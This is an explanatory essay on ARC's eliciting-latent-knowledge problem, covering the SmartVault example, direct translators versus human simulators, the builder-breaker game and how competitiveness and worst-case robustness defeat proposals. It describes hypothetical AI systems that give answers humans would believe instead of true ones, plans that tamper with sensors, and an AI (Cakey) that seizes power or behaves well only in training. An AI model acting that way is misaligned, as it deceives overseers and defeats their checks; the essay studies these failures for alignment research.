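# Did requiring solutions to be both competitive and worst-case make eliciting latent knowledge unsolvable?

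## The problem of getting a model to report what it knows

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to answer questions with what it knows, including questions whose answers humans cannot check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that researches how to align machine learning systems with human interests, posed the problem under this name in December 2021. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described the problem and a series of possible training methods, and found a way for each method to fail. Paul Christiano and Mark Xu worked at ARC, and Ajeya Cotra at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The three researchers credited others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with being interested in a closely related problem, "ontology identification", long before them.

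The difficulty arises because developers train models by rewarding outputs that people judge to be good, and people judge by what they can see. If a model has learned more about a situation than its judges have, it can receive full reward for answers that match the judges' beliefs rather than the facts.

### The SmartVault

The standard example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that holds a diamond, a camera and many sensors and actuators, which in the right combination can stop even a sophisticated robbery. The owners can watch the camera but do not know how to work the actuators, so they build an AI system to do it. Its main component is the predictor, a model that takes the camera's observations so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. Humans judge whether forecast footage looks good, and another model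 learns to imitate their judgements. A search procedure then tries many action sequences and picks one whose forecast footage scores well.

This lets the owners use plans they could not have devised and cannot understand. But the search selects plans based on the footage they produce, and a plan can make the diamond look safe on camera either by keeping it safe or by tampering with the camera.

Christiano and colleagues thought installing more cameras was sensible but did not want to rely on it, since a sophisticated enough plan might defeat all the sensors at once. A human guard is in effect one more sensor, and in the worst case the system incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report itself. The researchers also disliked that the owners would have to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from their own security system.

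Once someone has tampered with the camera, the footage no longer depends on what happens in the room, so the predictor can forecast it correctly only if its computation takes the tampering into account. In that limited sense, the predictor knows about the tampering. The owners could therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in natural language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, they can discard the plan without understanding how the theft would have worked.

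### One theft and two reporters

To train the reporter, the owners need examples with known answers. The obvious source is situations simple enough for humans to be sure what happened, for instance because a weak AI is running the vault and any tampering is clumsy. The owners then hope that the trained reporter will also answer correctly in situations they cannot judge. Christiano and colleagues found this hope plausible at first sight because the predictor has already worked out what is going on, and translating the result into words may be the most natural way to answer.

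*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), which retells the problem for outsiders, illustrates how the hope could fail with a theft. A thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens and leaves with the diamond. Suppose he does it badly, and the footage shows a hand, some tape and a crooked picture. The humans label this case "the diamond is gone", and a reporter can match their label in at least two ways.

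One way to answer is to read the parts of the predictor's computation that track the diamond, which place it in the thief's bag, and put that into words. A reporter that answers from what the predictor has computed about the world is a direct translator. The other way is to compute, from only the footage and the sequence of actions, what a human would believe after seeing them, and output that belief. A reporter that does this is a human simulator. Anyone who sees the hand and the tape will believe that the diamond is gone, so the human simulator is also right in this case.

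Now suppose that the thief has practised, and the photograph goes up without leaving any trace on the footage.

| Case | What the footage shows | Human answer to "Is the diamond there?" | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | Diamond on pedestal | Yes (correct) | Yes | Yes |
| Open theft | Empty pedestal | No (correct) | No | No |
| Clumsy photograph | Hand, tape, crooked picture | No (correct) | No | No |
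| Perfect photograph | Diamond on pedestal | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

Training measures error only on labelled cases, and the owners chose cases that humans would judge correctly. On those cases, the direct translator, which computes the truth, and a reporter that computes what a human would answer both score perfectly. Gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters step by step to reduce its error, could arrive at either. Adding the perfect photograph to the training cases would make the problem worse, because humans would label it "yes" and training would then penalise the direct translator for being right. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such labelling errors aside and asked how to get the right reporter even from flawless labels.

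If training does produce the human simulator, the owners still have their original problem. The search will favour any plan that fools a human, and the reporter's answers will indicate that the plan worked.

To make the example concrete, the 2021 report models both the predictor and the human as reasoning with Bayes nets, networks of variables in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that feed into it. A human's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The direct translator searches these points for the diamond and gives the human category that its position falls under. The human simulator copies only the footage and the actions into the human's net, then infers the rest as a human would. Christiano and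 colleagues accepted that no real model will be this tidy, but they saw no reason why an honest reporter should be impossible in the tidy case, and they doubted that a messier model would make one easier to train.

The labels do nothing to prevent ordinary training from producing human simulators, though this doesn't establish that it does produce them. The same gap appears in examples that don't involve vaults. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learns from an engineer's verdicts to mark code as correct or incorrect. Even if every verdict in training is right, the model may have learned to predict the engineer's verdict rather than whether the code is correct, and the two differ when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to find. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a proposal for training models to behave as if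 under better oversight, also still uses the pair of terms.

### The builder and the breaker

In an earlier essay, *My research methodology*, Christiano described his way of working as alternating between a plausible alignment algorithm and a plausible story about how it fails. The ELK report turns this into a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". Here is one round, using the vault example.

1. The builder proposes a training strategy: train the reporter on questions that humans can answer with confidence.
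2. The breaker proposes a test case in which the strategy might fail: the predictor and the human use different Bayes nets.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce in that case: the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead: the human simulator.
5. The builder may argue that the scenario is implausible, by asking for more detail until an inconsistency turns up or by showing that training would find the good reporter after all.

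If the builder's argument succeeds, the breaker has to find another test case; otherwise, the builder has to find another strategy. ARC hoped the game would end either with a method that looked sound in theory and was ready for experiments, or with a test case that defeated every strategy and undermined the intuition that ELK should be possible.

Step 5 can rule out a failure story. In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes one about a model that makes forecasts by simulating the world at the level of atoms. The story was incoherent because no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. He then replaced the atomic simulation with a coarser model whose concepts were alien to humans, and the difficulty came back.

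The breaker only has to describe a coherent scenario, not a likely one, and a strategy also fails if it needs far more resources than ordinary training. The breaker's burden is otherwise fairly heavy, because a counterexample has to show that the model gave a clearly bad answer despite knowing better.

First, the model must understand the question. Being able to predict how humans would answer almost any hypothetical question that clarifies the terms is enough. Second, the answer must be unambiguously wrong, which usually requires asking about a central instance of something concrete. Swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with the original qualifies, but replacing its atoms one at a time over many years does not. Finally, the model must know that the answer is wrong. The best evidence for this is that the model correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while its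 reporter denies that the event happened.

Christiano and colleagues did not formally define knowledge and relied on human judgement instead. They listed informal signs of it, such as a feature of the model's computation that reliably tracks the fact in question and improves the model's performance by doing so. They were willing to ignore borderline cases. If an AI's model of influenza involves viruses and its overseers believe in miasma, for example, a disputed answer about miasma is not a compelling counterexample. The known failures are clear enough to judge without a definition, including the perfect photograph and the equally plain questions on which the human simulator fails. If they were borderline, the lack of a definition would be a serious objection, because no one could reliably judge whether a proposed solution had failed.

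### Why ARC put so much weight on it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) called ELK "central to alignment" in its announcement, *ARC's first technical report*. The main argument for this relied on a plan for "outer alignment", the task of constructing a reward that people would be happy for an AI to maximise. Christiano and colleagues illustrated the plan with Cakey, an AI rewarded in training for making delicious cakes. Once it is clever enough, Cakey seizes power and forces everyone to rate its cakes ten out of ten for ever.

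They sketched an alternative in which developers would extract the skills and knowledge that Cakey would have acquired, without training Cakey itself. Developers would search for instructions that let humans, with AI assistance, bake equally good cakes. The most useful instructions might include an opaque model of the world, so the developers would also need ELK, a mapping from that model to things people care about, such as whether people are alive. The assisted humans could then score predicted futures, chiefly by whether they keep people safe and leave the harder choices to wiser successors, and developers would use those scores to train a replacement for Cakey. Christiano and colleagues expected problems at every stage but thought that the mapping accounted for much of the plan's difficulty. That judgement was about a rough plan and depends on their view that the other stages are easier.

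They gave two further reasons. First, an AI might behave well in training and seek power after deployment. Preventing that, like solving ELK, requires some way of preferring an honest model to a dishonest one with the same training error. Second, they had noticed that people who were optimistic about alignment either expected ELK to be easy in practice or hoped to rely on weaker AI systems until someone solved it. Nobody they had spoken to was willing to leave it unsolved permanently. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution existed in the worst case, and a 25% chance of progress within a year large enough to change the outlook.

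### The question in three premises

Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for new strategies for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Prizes for ELK proposals*, its announcement, described ELK as "currently unsolved in the worst case". In 2026 ARC still refers readers of its website to the ELK report for its broader agenda, but says it is now working on outperforming random sampling in understanding the outputs of neural networks. Anthropic still lists ELK among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise.

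A natural suspicion is that ARC asked for too much. It accepted only solutions that were cheap and that worked however training shaped the model, and perhaps no method could be both. To blame the combined standard for the stalemate is to accept three premises:

1. Work on ELK stalled. ARC's change of direction is evidence for this, and so is a personal overview by one of its researchers in 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which puts mechanistic anomaly detection, an approach meant to catch models producing good-looking outputs for the wrong reasons, "mostly on the back burner". But researchers also leave a problem when they think they have found a better route to it.
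2. Work on ELK would not have stalled under a weaker standard. If proposals fail even when they may cost more, or need only work for the models that training usually produces, then the fault lies with the problem.
3. The weaker standard would still have addressed the problem that matters. A reporter that is reliable only where humans could have checked the answer anyway would meet some standard, but it would be no help against the perfect photograph.

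The sections that follow test these premises.

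## What each requirement demands

ARC's two requirements, competitiveness and worst-case robustness, are both stricter than they sound. ARC partly offset this by setting aside several difficulties that a working solution would have to face.

### Competitiveness

Competitiveness requires a solution to perform about as well as the unaligned benchmark while using only slightly more resources. The unaligned benchmark is the most efficient ordinary training run for a task, the one a developer would choose if safety did not matter. Christiano and colleagues specify it by an architecture, a loss function that measures the model's error, and an optimisation algorithm that searches for parameters with low loss. The task might be to predict video, guess how people would label images, or earn reward in some environment.

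A solution to ELK modifies the architecture and the training procedure. The new model has to take the same inputs and produce the same outputs as before, and then be able to answer a question in natural language. It also has to meet four conditions:

- Training uses about as much computation as training the benchmark.
- The trained model runs in about the same time.
- When nobody asks it a question, its loss is about the same.
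- When somebody does ask, it never gives an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another.

Competitiveness covers running time, loss and the resources used in training. Without the condition on loss, a developer could get an honest model by training a poor one, because a predictor too weak to foresee camera tampering has no knowledge of tampering to withhold. Running time matters because the SmartVault's search tries many plans, so a reporter that took an hour over each plan would be useless however few resources its training used.

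ARC put no number on "about the same". Christiano and colleagues wanted a solution to need only a small amount more computation than the benchmark, and ideally they wanted the extra computation to scale sublinearly, so that its share shrinks as training runs grow. Suppose a method adds 10% to a training run that uses a million units of computation. The share stays at 10% if the extra computation grows in proportion to the benchmark's. If it grows with the square root of the benchmark's computation, the share falls to 1% at 100 million units and 0.1% at 10 billion.

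In *My research methodology*, Christiano wrote that a theoretical argument might show that the extra resources an aligned system needs are bounded. But it matters a great deal whether it needs 1.01 or 101 times as much as the unaligned version, and researchers would have to measure that. The formal conditions count only computation. Christiano treats human labour less formally, remarking that developers would still have to collect the training data even after someone had argued that doing so would not be prohibitively expensive.

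Competitiveness allows for slow procedures, as long as nobody has to run them. Christiano and colleagues wanted to describe how a team of people, given enough time, could recognise the correct translation between a predictor's concepts and their own. They did not expect anyone to have that time. They hoped a convincing description might supply a loss function that developers could use to train a reporter efficiently.

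### Worst-case robustness

Worst-case robustness requires a solution to work for every model that training could plausibly produce, however unlikely. For example, ARC required a training strategy to work if the predictor reasoned with a single tidy Bayes net, "regardless of how likely that is".

The word "plausibly" matters a great deal because it excludes stories that contradict themselves or the laws of physics. It also excludes a reporter that answers correctly until 2022 and then says "banana" to everything, because Christiano and colleagues thought realistic regularisation (standard techniques for discouraging needlessly complicated models) would prevent it. Models too weak to speak a natural language don't count either.

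The set of failure stories that count can also change. If every algorithm looks doomed, Christiano re-examines the stories, and he may add an assumption about the world that he thinks makes alignment possible and discard any story that violates it. Even so, Christiano and colleagues described themselves as more open to "weird" counterexamples than Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was in his similar 2015 methodology.

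They allowed that the messiness of real models might change when a method fails. As a caricature, they imagined a method that works on Bayes nets of up to a billion parameters. On a realistic model, it might keep working up to a trillion parameters, because most of them would not belong to any single picture of the world. Messiness would then delay the method's failure without preventing it.

### Adversarial inputs, proofs and failure rates

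Researchers who study adversarial inputs usually take one trained model and look for the input on which it does worst. ARC's worst case ranges over the models that a training method might produce. The two overlap in the vault example, where searching for plans whose footage scores well tends to give the reporter inputs that fool people. Even there, a false answer from the reporter doesn't count as a failure of the method if the plan fooled the predictor as well as the humans.

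A low failure rate is not enough either. If a method produces a direct translator in 999 training runs out of 1,000 and a human simulator in the remaining one, it fails ARC's test, because the bad outcome is plausible. It also doesn't help if a reporter is wrong on only a tiny share of questions, because a human simulator may answer nearly everything correctly and still be wrong about the perfect photograph.

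ARC did not ask for a proof, and Christiano wrote that he didn't expect to have one. At best he hoped for convincing arguments and some years in which people tried and failed to find a plausible failure story. He thought experiments could still reveal failures that nobody had anticipated. In practice, "every plausible model" means every model that determined critics think of.

One commenter on *My research methodology* proposed a scale of strictness, running from the most lenient standard to the most demanding:

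1. The developers can tell a story about how the scheme works.
2. They have looked hard for failures, and failure does not seem the most likely outcome.
3. They have looked hard and cannot think of a plausible failure.
4. They cannot think of a failure that is logically and physically possible.
5. They can write out an argument that the scheme won't fail, from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true.

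The commenter placed Christiano's method at level 3. Christiano replied that he saw little difference between levels 3 and 4, since the aim was to make the best remaining failure story less and less plausible until it was obviously absurd. He regarded level 5 as a more distant stopping point and expected experiments to take over from theory as researchers moved toward it.

The lack of a sharp line between plausible and implausible counterexamples is a weakness. Computer scientists analysing the worst case for an ordinary algorithm can write down the exact graph on which it runs slowly, but nobody can specify a story about the world so completely. Christiano conceded this and compared the situation to the beginnings of modern cryptography, when researchers told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at formal definitions. Until alignment has such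 definitions, two careful people can disagree about whether a counterexample counts, and can only ask for more detail.

### The combined standard

ARC stated its conditions mostly in words. In symbols, the combined standard comes to something like this:

∃P ∀B ∀M ∈ S(P, B): C(M) ≈ C(B), T(M) ≈ T(B), L(M) ≈ L(B) and H(M)

Here P is a training procedure and B is an unaligned benchmark. S(P, B) is the set of models that P could plausibly produce when a developer applies it to B, and M is any one of them. C is the computation spent on training, T is running time, and L is the loss when nobody asks a question. H(M) means that M is honest in ARC's sense, which is that it never answers a question with something it unambiguously knows to be worse than another answer. The requirement is that there is a single training procedure such that, for every benchmark, every model the procedure could plausibly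 produce from it takes about as much computation to train and time to run as the benchmark, performs about as well, and answers honestly.

The formal problem statement applies to one benchmark at a time. The condition "for every B" reflects ARC's wider aim of finding strategies that work no matter how far developers scale up their models.

The developer has to choose P before knowing how the model will turn out. The requirement would be far easier to meet if each possible model only had to have some procedure that suits it. In the simple Bayes-net case, anyone who already knew how the predictor's variables corresponded to human concepts could write the direct translator by hand. ARC wanted a procedure that finds the translator without being given that correspondence. The procedure may inspect the trained predictor, and the problem statement explicitly allows developers to train the benchmark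 model first and fine-tune it afterwards, but all of this counts towards the overhead.

All the conditions must hold in the worst case, so a method has to be competitive there as well as honest. Christiano had already worked this way before the ELK report. He would reject an algorithm if he could tell any story in which it was either uncompetitive or "egregiously misaligned", meaning that the AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. A breaker can therefore defeat a method by describing a plausible world in which it would be uncompetitive, without showing that it actually is. One of the 2021 proposals failed because of a counterexample of this kind. For the question of whether the combined standard caused the stalemate, this is probably its most important feature, because a method could be honest in every plausible case and competitive in nearly all of them and still fail.

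### What ARC conceded

ARC was lenient in other respects. It asked only for "narrow" elicitation, which covers straightforward questions with unambiguous answers. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the limits with a man, Bob, who has tiny machines in his brain. Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he answers 7 because the machines nudged one of his neurons. A model that attributes the 7 to chance passes, since people expect no further explanation of a random choice. Suppose Alice then asks for the capital of France, and a machine that has replaced part of Bob's brain works out the answer and makes him say "Paris". A model that reports that Bob learned this at school fails, because people have a definite idea of how someone remembers a fact, and in this case it is wrong.

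This concession means that narrow ELK misses some things that matter. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement, designed with superhuman skill, that leads a viewer to decide five years later to devote himself to making paperclips. Narrow ELK would not flag the advertisement. They hoped to handle such manipulation separately, by checking what the same person would have concluded after watching other advertisements that had seemed just as harmless beforehand, but they were unsure this would work.

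Assuming flawless labels also favours the builder, since wrong labels reward the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues thought a method that robustly favoured the direct translator would probably tolerate a few wrong labels.

They also had ideas for reducing errors. One was to compare each answer with an alternative and penalise it only if the alternative was unambiguously better. Another was to train AI critics to point out how a judge might be mistaken. They thought this help would let judges be confident about a reasonable number of cases, with an error rate of one in a billion, and did not consider this extraordinary. That seems a lot to assume, and they acknowledged that others, including Yudkowsky, had put more weight on data quality as an obstacle.

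Christiano and colleagues also assumed that AI assistants trained under proposals such as debate and iterated amplification would do science and describe their findings honestly, within the limits of their abilities and the available time and resources. Under these proposals, developers train AI systems only on tasks that can be broken down repeatedly until a human can judge the smallest pieces directly. Christiano and colleagues warned that the proposals were incomplete and might not be viable. Christiano had spent some time on the obstacles to them, and he thought that the most severe difficulties arose even if the assistants worked.

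ARC also worked without a formal definition of knowledge, and Christiano and colleagues did not expect to have one until someone solved the problem. Without one, nobody could prove that a successful method met the honesty condition.

The 2021 proposals failed even when granted flawless labels, trustworthy assistants, and questions with clear answers, so problems with any of these can't explain the failure.

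### Why ARC required both

ARC argued for competitiveness because Christiano and colleagues worried that AI systems which choose plans humans cannot understand might prove very effective. Someone would then have a strong incentive to build them, and might deploy them despite serious risks. A safe method that costs far more would protect only the developers willing to pay for it.

Alignment researchers call this extra burden the "alignment tax". In a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, markovial and Dakara define it to include developers' time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. The tax ranges from zero, where there is no reason to deploy an unaligned system, to a maximum, where aligning a system destroys all its usefulness. They credit Christiano with distinguishing between reducing the tax and making developers and governments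 willing to accept it. The competitiveness requirement is entirely about reducing the tax, so the case for it weakens if developers would accept a large tax or if governments could make them.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training AI agents on reward functions learned from people, likewise called for alignment methods without drawbacks in cost or performance. The aim, as with ARC, was to remove the incentive to build unaligned agents. It also called for methods that keep working as agents become superhuman, since anything else would be a stopgap. This scalability requirement is weaker than worst-case robustness, because it does not by itself rule out a method that fails only on a model that training could conceivably produce but probably never will.

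ARC planned to have AI keep people safe and leave the harder choices to wiser successors. This plan also required competitiveness, because Christiano and colleagues expected it to go well only if the AI was as capable as the unaligned systems it was competing with.

The case for worst-case robustness began with the concern that a method that depends on AI being unable to outsmart people might work on human-level systems and then fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop another. Researchers might get no clear warning, because the failure would be hard to study until the danger was close. Rapid progress would make both problems worse.

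The worst-case requirement also had practical appeal, because it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice. A method that has to work everywhere also has to work in toy cases simple enough to analyse on paper. Christiano and colleagues thought they could examine many strategies this way in the time it would take to build and test one. Christiano had made much the same argument in *My research methodology*, where he also accepted that this standard was much harder to meet and that the task might be impossible. He put the chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He thought that even a failed search would probably identify simple situations in which misalignment seems inevitable, which he considered worthwhile.

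These arguments do not all support the same requirement. The fear that a method will suddenly break down is a good reason to want methods that keep working as models grow, but a weaker reason to reject a method over a case that may never arise at any scale. ARC justified rejecting methods over such cases by arguing that little was known about what future models would learn, and that it was convenient to work on paper.

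Both requirements predate the ELK report, and the SmartVault closely follows an unaligned benchmark from one of Christiano's earlier posts. The ELK report added a reason for imposing the requirements together. Christiano and colleagues wanted to remove the economic incentive to take risks, even in the pessimistic case where AI systems quickly build extremely useful pictures of the world that nobody can understand.

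### Four possible standards

Both requirements come in degrees. A developer might accept a method that doubles the cost of training but not one that multiplies it by 101, or might ignore failures below some probability. For simplicity, the table treats each requirement as either kept or dropped. The examples come from the ELK report and show what kinds of methods could be considered under each standard, though they might not succeed.

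| | Competitiveness kept | Competitiveness dropped |
|---|---|---|
| **Worst-case robustness kept** | The combined standard: honest for every plausible model, at close to the benchmark's cost. No example known in 2021. | Honest for every plausible model, at any cost. Example: people and AI assistants study the predictor for as long as it takes to find the correct translation. |
| **Worst-case robustness dropped** | Honest for the models that training usually produces, at close to the benchmark's cost. Example: train several different reporters on one predictor and reject a plan if any of them reports tampering. | Honest for the models that training usually produces, at any cost. Example: the same group of reporters, with very careful labelling and as much help for the judges from debate and amplification as possible. |

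## Which requirement defeats which proposal

Christiano and colleagues test nine proposals in the builder-breaker game. One simply trains on easy questions, three try to give the reporter better labels, and five penalise features that a human simulator is expected to have. All nine counterexamples rely on the worst-case requirement, since none comes with evidence that training usually produces the bad reporter.

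The competitiveness requirement defeats only one proposal, AI-assisted science. The others would still fail if developers could spend as much as they liked. That one failure has large consequences, though, because the builder needs the later proposals only if AI-assisted science is too expensive.

### Better labels

Training on easy questions fails however much the developer spends. The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer in every case that people can judge, so more labels for such cases can't distinguish them.

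Friedl and colleagues proved a version of this in 2026. They represent training as a causal influence diagram, a graph that shows which variables affect which others, what an agent can observe and what earns it reward. Their theorem covers agents that choose the best policy however the environment changes, and training strategies that do not favour any such agent over another that does equally well in training. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training cases but would make one elsewhere. Rewarding true answers then favours exactly the same behaviour in training as rewarding answers the evaluator would accept, but different behaviour outside it. Such a training strategy may therefore produce the agent that simulates the evaluator.

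Cost plays no part in this proof, which assumes that every agent makes the best possible use of what it knows. The proof shows only that training *may* produce the simulator and doesn't estimate how often. That possibility is enough to rule out a method that must work in the worst case, but a developer who cared only about usual outcomes could accept the theorem and still use the method.

The theorem is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. It doesn't apply if the evaluator is right everywhere, or if the training strategy selects between agents using anything besides their behaviour. It assumes that the agent and the humans describe the world with the same variables, which excludes ontology mismatch. Under a companion theorem, if the evaluator makes mistakes during training and an agent can learn their pattern, every agent of this kind ends up simulating the evaluator. Because that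 failure is certain, dropping worst-case robustness wouldn't prevent it. ARC excludes this case by assuming flawless labels.

The builder can beat the human simulator by taking labels from someone who knows more than the people watching the footage. A trusted human operates the vault by hand, tries to fool other humans, and then labels what happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer who thinks of 12, 17 and 90 checks those and finds nothing wrong. Training now penalises a reporter that answers as the observer would, while the direct translator answers correctly as long as the predictor has worked out what the operator did.

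The breaker responds with a reporter that uses only human concepts but reasons with them more thoroughly than any human could. It considers all hundred weaknesses and finds number 9. Perfect inference would take far too long even in a human's Bayes net, but this reporter only has to do as well as the predictor. If the predictor misses the operator's trick, the direct translator gets the answer wrong too, so no training case favours the direct translator. The two reporters give different answers only when the vault's AI uses an attack that no human could have planned, such as corrupting the computer's memory by exploiting a property of transistors that humans don't understand.

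More computation would let the bad reporter search human concepts more thoroughly, but it would still lack the concept it needs. Hiring more operators wouldn't help either, because Christiano and colleagues already use the human Bayes net to represent the combined knowledge of everyone who provides labels.

### When science costs more than training

Humans who lack a concept can try to learn it. In the next proposal, AI assistants help people do science, which Christiano and colleagues define broadly, to include reading a book or thinking through an argument as well as running experiments. The operator then uses this better understanding to plan attacks and label them. A reporter limited to the old human concepts would get these cases wrong, and training would penalise it.

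The counterexample is titled "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent, unlike science, doesn't have to proceed in steps that people can follow. There is no particular reason to expect the two to take the same effort to acquire the same knowledge, and either could take less. Christiano and colleagues compare a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. They thought the second might well take much more compute to train.

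If science is the slower process, it will run out of budget before humans understand everything the predictor has learned. The breaker can then describe a reporter that reasons with the best understanding of the world that science could give people in the time available. As far as the people and their assistants can tell, this reporter answers every training question correctly. It fails when the vault's AI exploits something missing from that understanding.

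Christiano and colleagues say openly that this is a counterexample only because a solution has to be competitive.

Suppose training the benchmark takes 100 units of computation, and developers will accept a solution that takes up to 110. Humans could learn everything the predictor knows through science, but suppose the assistants they would need take 300 units. The proposal would then fail the competitiveness requirement, even though it would produce an honest reporter.

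If developers raised their limit to 300 units, the proposal would pass in this example. But as long as they insist on worst-case robustness, the breaker can describe another plausible world in which science needs 3,000 units, and then one in which it needs 30,000. Relaxing competitiveness by a fixed factor therefore helps little unless someone can show that science never takes more than a certain multiple of what ordinary training takes. Without such a bound, developers can escape the counterexample only by removing the limit or accepting that the method will sometimes exceed it.

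### Imitative generalization and ontology mismatch

Another way round the cost of science is to let gradient descent find the new concepts and then give them to humans. This is the idea of imitative generalization, which searches through possible changes to the human Bayes net for the one that would most improve human predictions. In symbols, it looks for the change z that maximises

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

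P(z) is the probability humans give to the change. P(y | x, z) is the probability they would give to the observed outcome y in case x if they accepted the change, and the sum runs over all the cases in the data. In the vault example, x is the early footage and the actions, and y is what the camera showed afterwards. Humans could not make all these judgements, so models learn to imitate them.

For example, humans might never have thought to test the claim that repeatedly reading one memory location can corrupt the locations next to it. If accepting the claim helps them predict when the camera feed will behave oddly, the search will favour it, and they can use it to plan and label new attacks. The P(z) term stops the search from choosing a change that fits the data but that humans find absurd.

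If this works, humans get the best Bayes net that their computing budget can find, instead of the best one they could find through science on the same budget. Christiano and colleagues considered imitative generalization even more speculative than debate and amplification, and assumed for the sake of argument that its technical problems could be solved. *Notes on learning the prior*, a later review of the underlying idea, likewise treats it as an instructive exercise rather than a complete plan.

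The proposal works only if the new net still contains familiar concepts such as "diamond" and "robber". In the worst case, the net that predicts best does not use them. The old labels may also remain but with different meanings, which is at least as bad because humans might not notice. Humans could then predict the footage extremely well and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room.

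This is ontology mismatch, in which the predictor represents the world in terms that don't match human concepts. The simplest examples come from physics, such as an AI that thinks in terms of atoms while humans think about solid objects. Christiano and colleagues found this kind of example useful but didn't consider it very likely, and they suspected that science would handle it unusually well. An AI might instead use higher-level concepts than ours. For example, it could forecast events from principles of sociology that don't refer to what any individual believes or wants.

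The ELK researchers worried far more that the mismatch between a model's concepts and human ones would be messy and have no simple description. They pointed out that people who looked inside the large language models of 2021 recognised some of the computation but not a good deal of it. Those models might mostly use human concepts, and they might also become harder to understand as they improved. The researchers didn't know how much of ELK's remaining difficulty lay in finding the correspondence between the two sets of concepts; it might be 50% or 5%. They tentatively thought that much of the rest lay in models that do their own learning or planning while they run.

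Imitative generalization would still fail on this counterexample with a larger budget. The larger budget would produce a Bayes net that predicts better, but nothing suggests that such a net would be more likely to represent diamonds.

### Would the mismatch survive an unlimited budget?

The builder turned to imitative generalization only because science needed too much computation. When Christiano and colleagues ask whether ontology mismatch leaves them stuck, they assume that science cannot find the predictor's Bayes net "unless it uses much more computation than the unaligned benchmark". Without the competitiveness requirement, they would have no reason to assume this.

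With an unlimited budget, humans and their assistants could keep doing science until they understood everything the predictor had learned. They would get there by steps they could follow, so the word "diamond" would keep its meaning. The predictor might still represent the world in alien terms, but nobody would have to translate them. The people providing the labels could understand any attack, so a reporter that simulated them would give true answers. Friedl and colleagues' theorem would no longer apply, since it requires an evaluator who makes a mistake somewhere.

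This argument depends on the assistants being honest, which ARC assumed. That is a lot to assume over an unlimited programme of research, because the assistants would keep learning things that humans had not yet checked. If developers needed a solution to ELK to trust the assistants, the argument would be circular.

It also requires that science can discover everything that gradient descent can. In the counterexample about cost, science is only slower, but a breaker could claim that it never discovers some things at all. Christiano and colleagues said a builder would be entitled to argue that groups of humans can learn anything that gradient descent can. But they couldn't see how to make that argument against a breaker who answers "no" whenever the builder asks whether humans could learn some feature of the world by a particular method.

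Another argument that the mismatch would survive is that nobody has said how a human would recognise the correct translation. Christiano and colleagues imagine a case in which we might recognise it easily. Aliens who are simulating our universe give us the code and enough computing power to run it. Working out the simulation's rules unaided might have taken us tens of thousands of years. With the code, we might find how its parts correspond to ordinary objects in a few years, and the correspondence might be obvious once we saw it.

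An unlimited budget might let people find the right correspondence, but it doesn't supply the required description of how they would recognise it. It lets people examine more candidate translations for longer. If two candidates agree on everything people can check, though, more time won't reveal which is the direct translator.

These arguments are about different tasks. An unlimited budget doesn't solve the problem of translating an alien model, but it may make the translation unnecessary. If the assistants are honest, as ARC granted, and science is slow but not powerless, as in the counterexample to science, then humans could eventually learn what they need despite the ontology mismatch. The competitiveness requirement therefore matters more than its one explicit use suggests, because without it the builder might never have had to face that mismatch.

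That conclusion holds only if the budget is unlimited. If a developer were willing to spend three or thirty times what the benchmark costs, there would still be a plausible world in which science cost more, and the developer would again have to look for a translation.

### Penalties on complexity and computation

Better labels had not been enough, so Christiano and colleagues looked for a feature of the reporter's internal structure that would distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. Training would then minimise the reporter's error plus a penalty for any feature that suggested a human simulator. With flawless labels both reporters have the same error, so training would favour the one with the smaller penalty.

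The human simulator must contain a whole model of how humans think, while the direct translator only has to define each human concept in the predictor's terms. A penalty on complexity might therefore favour the translator. The builder can increase the translator's advantage by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as which locations contain diamonds. A translator for that question needs very few definitions, but a simulator still needs most of the human model.

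The breaker replies by making the predictor larger. The human model stays the same size, but the definitions grow longer as the predictor's terms move further from human ones, from solid objects down to molecules, atoms and fields. At some point, simulating a human becomes simpler than translating. Christiano had described this possibility in an earlier post, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. He suggested that the simplest way to get from the AI's picture of the world to the human one might be to generate footage from the AI's picture and then work out what a human would infer from it.

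Christiano and colleagues made this more precise with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell. Humans see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they think in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally. The direct translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator stores only the rules by which objects behave, which grow more slowly, so it is simpler if the objects are large enough. The researchers accepted that their example from physics could not be extended indefinitely, since the physical world has only finite complexity, but they expected other mismatches to have the same effect.

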